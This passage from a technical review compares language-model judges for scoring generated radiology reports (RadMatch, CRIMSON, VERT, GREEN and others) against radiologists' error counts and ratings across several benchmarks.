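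If adding explicit aspects helped, agreement with radiologists should improve on errors in those aspects. On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch agreed most with radiologists on four of the six clinical error categories, including location, but mostly by small margins. No metric agreed significantly with radiologists on wrong severity or on missing comparisons with earlier scans, although RadMatch and CRIMSON check both.

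On body CT, RadFact, which has no separate aspects, correlated best with the radiologists' counts of severity errors (0.22, against 0.09 for CRIMSON and 0.01 for RadMatch) and location errors (0.20, against 0.12 and 0.03). These results are weak evidence against RadMatch's attribute grades, because they compare each report's overall score with a count of one kind of error, and the radiologists logged few errors other than hallucinated findings. They don't support the idea that adding a severity field makes the overall score reflect severity better.

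### Weighting errors by severity

Severity weights have better support than extra aspects. In the ReXVal table, CRIMSON's weighted count outperforms its unweighted count in all four groups, by 0.04 to 0.08. Both counts come from the same judge's reading of the same reports, so only the weights differ. The confidence intervals overlap widely (0.61 to 0.83 and 0.67 to 0.86 in the first group, for example), but overlap is a crude check for two counts on the same 50 reports, and Baharoon and colleagues do not report a test of the paired difference. The four groups also share references and radiologists, so they are not independent confirmations.

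The gain may come mostly from leaving out insignificant errors. Baharoon and colleagues compared the counts with significant errors only, and CRIMSON gives benign errors zero weight. Any rule that removed insignificant errors should help with this target. The ablation of RadMatch's significance tiers supports this explanation. Corbière and colleagues used the same records to produce a count of all errors and a count without routine-tier errors, and correlated both with each benchmark's numbers.

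| Benchmark | What the radiologists recorded | RadMatch, all errors | RadMatch, significant errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | All errors | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| RadPref | All errors | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| RadPref | Ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | All errors | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | Significant errors | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| RadEvalExpert | Significant errors | 0.57 | 0.52 |

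The tiers help only on the significant errors in body CT. Radiologists considered only 29% of the errors in that benchmark significant, so the filter has many insignificant errors to remove. In RadEvalExpert, 84% of the errors are significant, and the filter mostly removes errors that radiologists would have counted. The differences on RadEvalExpert and on RadPref's ratings are within the margin of error.

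Stricter filters lower the correlation with significant errors on body CT, to 0.30 when only critical and urgent errors are counted and to 0.15 when only critical ones are. Few reports contain such errors, so most candidates tie at zero and the count can't rank them.

The tiers also distinguish RadMatch from the single prompt. On body CT, the single prompt asked only for significant errors but found 2.40 errors per report. The radiologists found 2.64 errors per report, of which 0.77 were significant, and RadMatch counted 1.15 as significant. The single prompt's count correlated about as strongly with the radiologists' insignificant errors (0.46) as with their significant ones (0.42). For RadMatch, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.45. Explicit rules about significance therefore helped the same model separate the two kinds of error in CT reports, whereas asking only for significant errors did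 not.

The opposite problem occurs on RadEvalExpert, where radiologists counted 3.94 significant errors per report, the single prompt counted 3.43, and RadMatch counted only 2.18. Rules that match one group's idea of a significant error can be too strict or too lenient for another group.

### Letting the judge choose the score

Bologna and colleagues published the main evidence against elaborate scoring in April 2026 and have since revised it. Their metric, VERT, uses GREEN's instructions but has the judge give the candidate an overall accuracy score between 0 and 1 after listing the errors in GREEN's six categories. VERT adds no clinical aspects and has no fixed weights.

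They compared it with GREEN, CRIMSON and FineRadScore. FineRadScore uses a language model to correct a candidate report line by line and grade the severity of each error. RadEvalExpert provides error counts for its Findings sections, and RaTE-Eval provides overall scores for its reports. The table gives the absolute value of Kendall's tau.

| Benchmark | Judge | GREEN score | GREEN count | FineRadScore | CRIMSON | VERT |
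|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadEvalExpert | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.332 | 0.561 | 0.173 | 0.264 | 0.371 |
| RadEvalExpert | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.319 | 0.507 | 0.378 | 0.263 | 0.338 |
| RadEvalExpert | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.293 | 0.510 | 0.233 | 0.201 | 0.329 |
| RaTE-Eval | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.420 | 0.197 | 0.137 | 0.218 | 0.447 |
| RaTE-Eval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.344 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.269 | 0.427 |
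| RaTE-Eval | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.432 | 0.246 | 0.195 | 0.295 | 0.453 |

CRIMSON falls below GREEN in all six rows, and FineRadScore does in five. Each row uses the same judge for all the metrics, so a weaker judge for the newer metrics cannot explain the gap, as it could in a comparison of published results. These results don't fully refute CRIMSON, because Baharoon and colleagues designed its instructions for GPT-5.2, and these judges may apply its long list of rules less reliably. With GPT-5.2, Corbière and colleagues found CRIMSON slightly ahead of GREEN on RadEvalExpert, 0.23 to 0.18. CRIMSON's rules also concern chest X-rays, so its low scores on RaTE-Eval's other scans are partly expected. Its low scores on the chest X-rays in RadEvalExpert are stronger evidence against it.

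GREEN's error count does best by far on RadEvalExpert but poorly on RaTE-Eval. The ranking of metrics therefore depends on whether clinicians counted errors or graded the whole report, a factor unrelated to how many aspects a metric covers.

Bologna and colleagues also tried two prompts that tell the judge how to score a report. Both contain rules for extracting and matching findings, such as requiring the side of the body to agree. In the formula prompt, the judge counts matched findings (M), significant errors (S) and insignificant errors (I), and calculates M / (M + 2S + 0.5I). In the rubric prompt, it chooses a score from described ranges, such as 0.50 to 0.74 for a report with several discrepancies or one significant error.

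They tested both prompts with two judges on half of each benchmark. Agreement was lower than GREEN's in six of the eight comparisons. Some differences are small, but the formula prompt reached 0.081 with GPT-4.1 mini on RadEvalExpert, against 0.350 for GREEN, and the rubric prompt reached 0.119 with Gemini on RaTE-Eval, against 0.313. The formula prompt had the model do its own arithmetic, so some of its shortfall may come from calculation errors that a program would avoid, but such errors can't explain the rubric prompt's shortfall.

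VERT outperformed GREEN by 0.03 to 0.10 in all four comparisons on the half of the data not used to choose the prompt. A language model that has already listed the errors seems to combine them into a score at least as well as GREEN's formula does. VERT's counts of location errors also agreed with radiologists 48% better than GREEN's, although both prompts define location errors in the same words. Agreement on an individual aspect can therefore change a lot even when the prompt names the same aspects.

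Bologna and colleagues added explicit clinical aspects to VERT's prompt, using a description of every error type and ten reports with radiologists' error counts. Agreement on RadEvalExpert rose from 0.359 to 0.445 with GPT-4.1 mini. Four examples that illustrated only false findings and omissions raised it to 0.444, so guidance on location or severity cannot be the main reason for the gain. Both sets of examples came with scores that fell by 0.15 for each significant error. This probably led the judge to base its score on the number of errors, which is what RadEvalExpert measures. On RaTE-Eval, where radiologists gave overall scores, the same two prompts changed agreement from 0.445 to 0.453 and 0.410. Ten random examples from either benchmark raised it to about 0.49.

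Bologna and colleagues obtained the highest agreement on RaTE-Eval by training Qwen3-30B, an open language model, on 1,486 of the benchmark's pairs to return only a score, with no list of errors. The model reached 0.578 on the test reports but only 0.185 on RadEvalExpert, so it seems to have learned how one group of raters gives scores. A high correlation is therefore not proof that a metric scores reports as a clinician would.

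### Eight judges on ReEvalMed's twelve aspects

In June 2026, Lu and colleagues returned to ReEvalMed with eight language-model judges whose instructions included all 12 aspects. Each judge compared the two reports in a pair, marked the differences, assigned each one to an aspect, and labelled it critical, significant or insignificant. The judge's verdict on the pair was "significant" if it labelled any difference critical or significant. Discrimination is again the share of significant pairs that the judge got right, and robustness is the share of harmless pairs it got right.

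In the one-pass version, the judge did everything in a single answer. In the two-pass version, it first listed the differences, and a second call judged the importance of each one using criteria written for the relevant aspect.

| Judge | One pass: discrimination | One pass: robustness | Two passes: discrimination | Two passes: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
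| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |

In one pass, seven of the eight judges caught more than 90% of the significant errors. The judges differed much more on the harmless pairs, where robustness ranged from 8% to 84%. Most judges noticed that something had changed but treated too many changes as dangerous, so knowing which aspects to check was evidently not the main difficulty.

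The two-pass version comes closest to the advice of Li and colleagues, since its second call included explicit clinical criteria for each aspect. It raised the average of discrimination and robustness for three judges, lowered it for four, and left Qwen3-8B's unchanged. GPT-5.1 improved from 70.5% to 82.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87.8% to 74.5%. LingShu-32B, which had the second-best average with one pass, treated almost every harmless change as significant with two. The criteria are not the only difference between the versions, since an error in the first call can also carry over into the second.

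The judges also did not use all the aspects in their instructions. They tended to label differences as description, location, severity or comparison, and seldom as uncertainty, terminology or type of scan. In two passes, GPT-5.1 assigned 113 pairs to description, although ReEvalMed has 60 pairs for that aspect.

ReEvalMed's trimmed harmless pairs also make these figures harder to interpret. Only three of the 16 combinations of judge and version did better on average than flagging the pairs with high BLEU scores, which is right 81% of the time. The figures may also understate robustness, because Lu and colleagues count a pair as harmless only if the judge lists at least one insignificant difference. A judge that listed no differences between "effusion is unchanged" and "no change in effusion" would get no credit, even though that answer is sensible.

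CRIMSON reached 75.0% discrimination and 80.5% robustness on the same pairs, and FineRadScore reached 86.5% and 68.5%. Both had an advantage over the eight judges, because Lu and colleagues used the test pairs to choose the best cut-off for each metric's score. CRIMSON ran on its trained version of MedGemma, a small model, and still matched FineRadScore overall, which ran on GPT-5.1.

Training also helped when Lu and colleagues trained small models themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 4,000 pairs, half with significant errors and half with harmless changes, and a clinician approved 93% of the 400 they checked. The models were trained first to imitate the correct annotations, then to prefer the correct severity label over the opposite one. Training raised MedGemma-4B in one pass from 49.0% discrimination and 9.0% robustness to 75.5% and 80.0%, almost exactly CRIMSON's result. Qwen3-8B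 in two passes went from 95.5% discrimination and 9.0% robustness to 78.5% and 70.5%, so it tolerated harmless changes better but missed more real errors.

These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Claude had worked out what counts as significant for each aspect by analysing ReEvalMed's test pairs, although it was told not to reuse or paraphrase them. Lu and colleagues also tested the models on 50 new pairs from Open-i, another chest X-ray collection, but untrained MedGemma-4B averaged 96% on them, so the test was too easy to show how much training helped.

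### A stronger judge

In *LLM-RadJudge* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the choice of language model made more difference than the wording of the prompt. The models counted ReXVal's six kinds of error. When GPT-4 had to list the errors before adding them up, its tau with the radiologists rose from 0.69 to 0.73. With the same two-step prompt, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro reached only about 0.58, and two Llama 2 models did worse. The categories were the same throughout, so the differences came from how the models applied them.

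Detailed clinical instructions were not enough to make a weak model a good judge either. In *Leveraging Professional Radiologists' Expertise to Enhance LLMs' Evaluation for Radiology Reports*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed instructions and five worked examples with a radiologist's help and tested them on 95 generated chest X-ray reports. With GPT-4, the tau between the overall scores and the human ratings was 0.48, against 0.29 for METEOR, the best older metric. With GPT-3.5, the same instructions did worse than the older metrics. A regression on GPT-4's scores for single sentences reached 0.64, but it was trained on the human ratings of the same 95 reports, so this figure is weak evidence of how well it would score new ones.

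By 2026 the gap between judges had narrowed, and several open models had passed the point up to which a stronger judge helps. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight judges, from the medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Seven of them reached 0.51 to 0.53 on RadEvalExpert and 0.40 to 0.48 on significant errors in body CT. GPT-6 Astra brought no clear gain over an open model with 27 billion parameters. Only MedGemma, the smallest judge, did much worse, at 0.38 and 0.17, often because it failed to return a valid matching of the findings. In CRIMSON, replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemma 4 31B as the judge lowered agreement by at most 0.05 on any of the four benchmarks.

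Letting the judges reason longer did not reliably help when Bologna and colleagues tested them with GREEN's instructions on RaTE-Eval. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.449 with little reasoning to 0.200 with a lot, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.432 to 0.205. The OpenAI models changed less, and not in a consistent direction.

Judges whose rankings of reports agree equally well with radiologists can still count different numbers of errors. On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch found 2.16 significant errors per report with GPT-6 Astra as the judge and 2.63 with GPT-4.1. That difference of 0.47 is slightly larger than the gap that Corbière and colleagues measured on MIMIC-CXR between the best chest X-ray generator (2.08 errors) and a fixed normal report written without looking at the image (2.53). A developer who changed the judge between two evaluations could therefore mistake the difference in counts for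 progress, or miss real progress.
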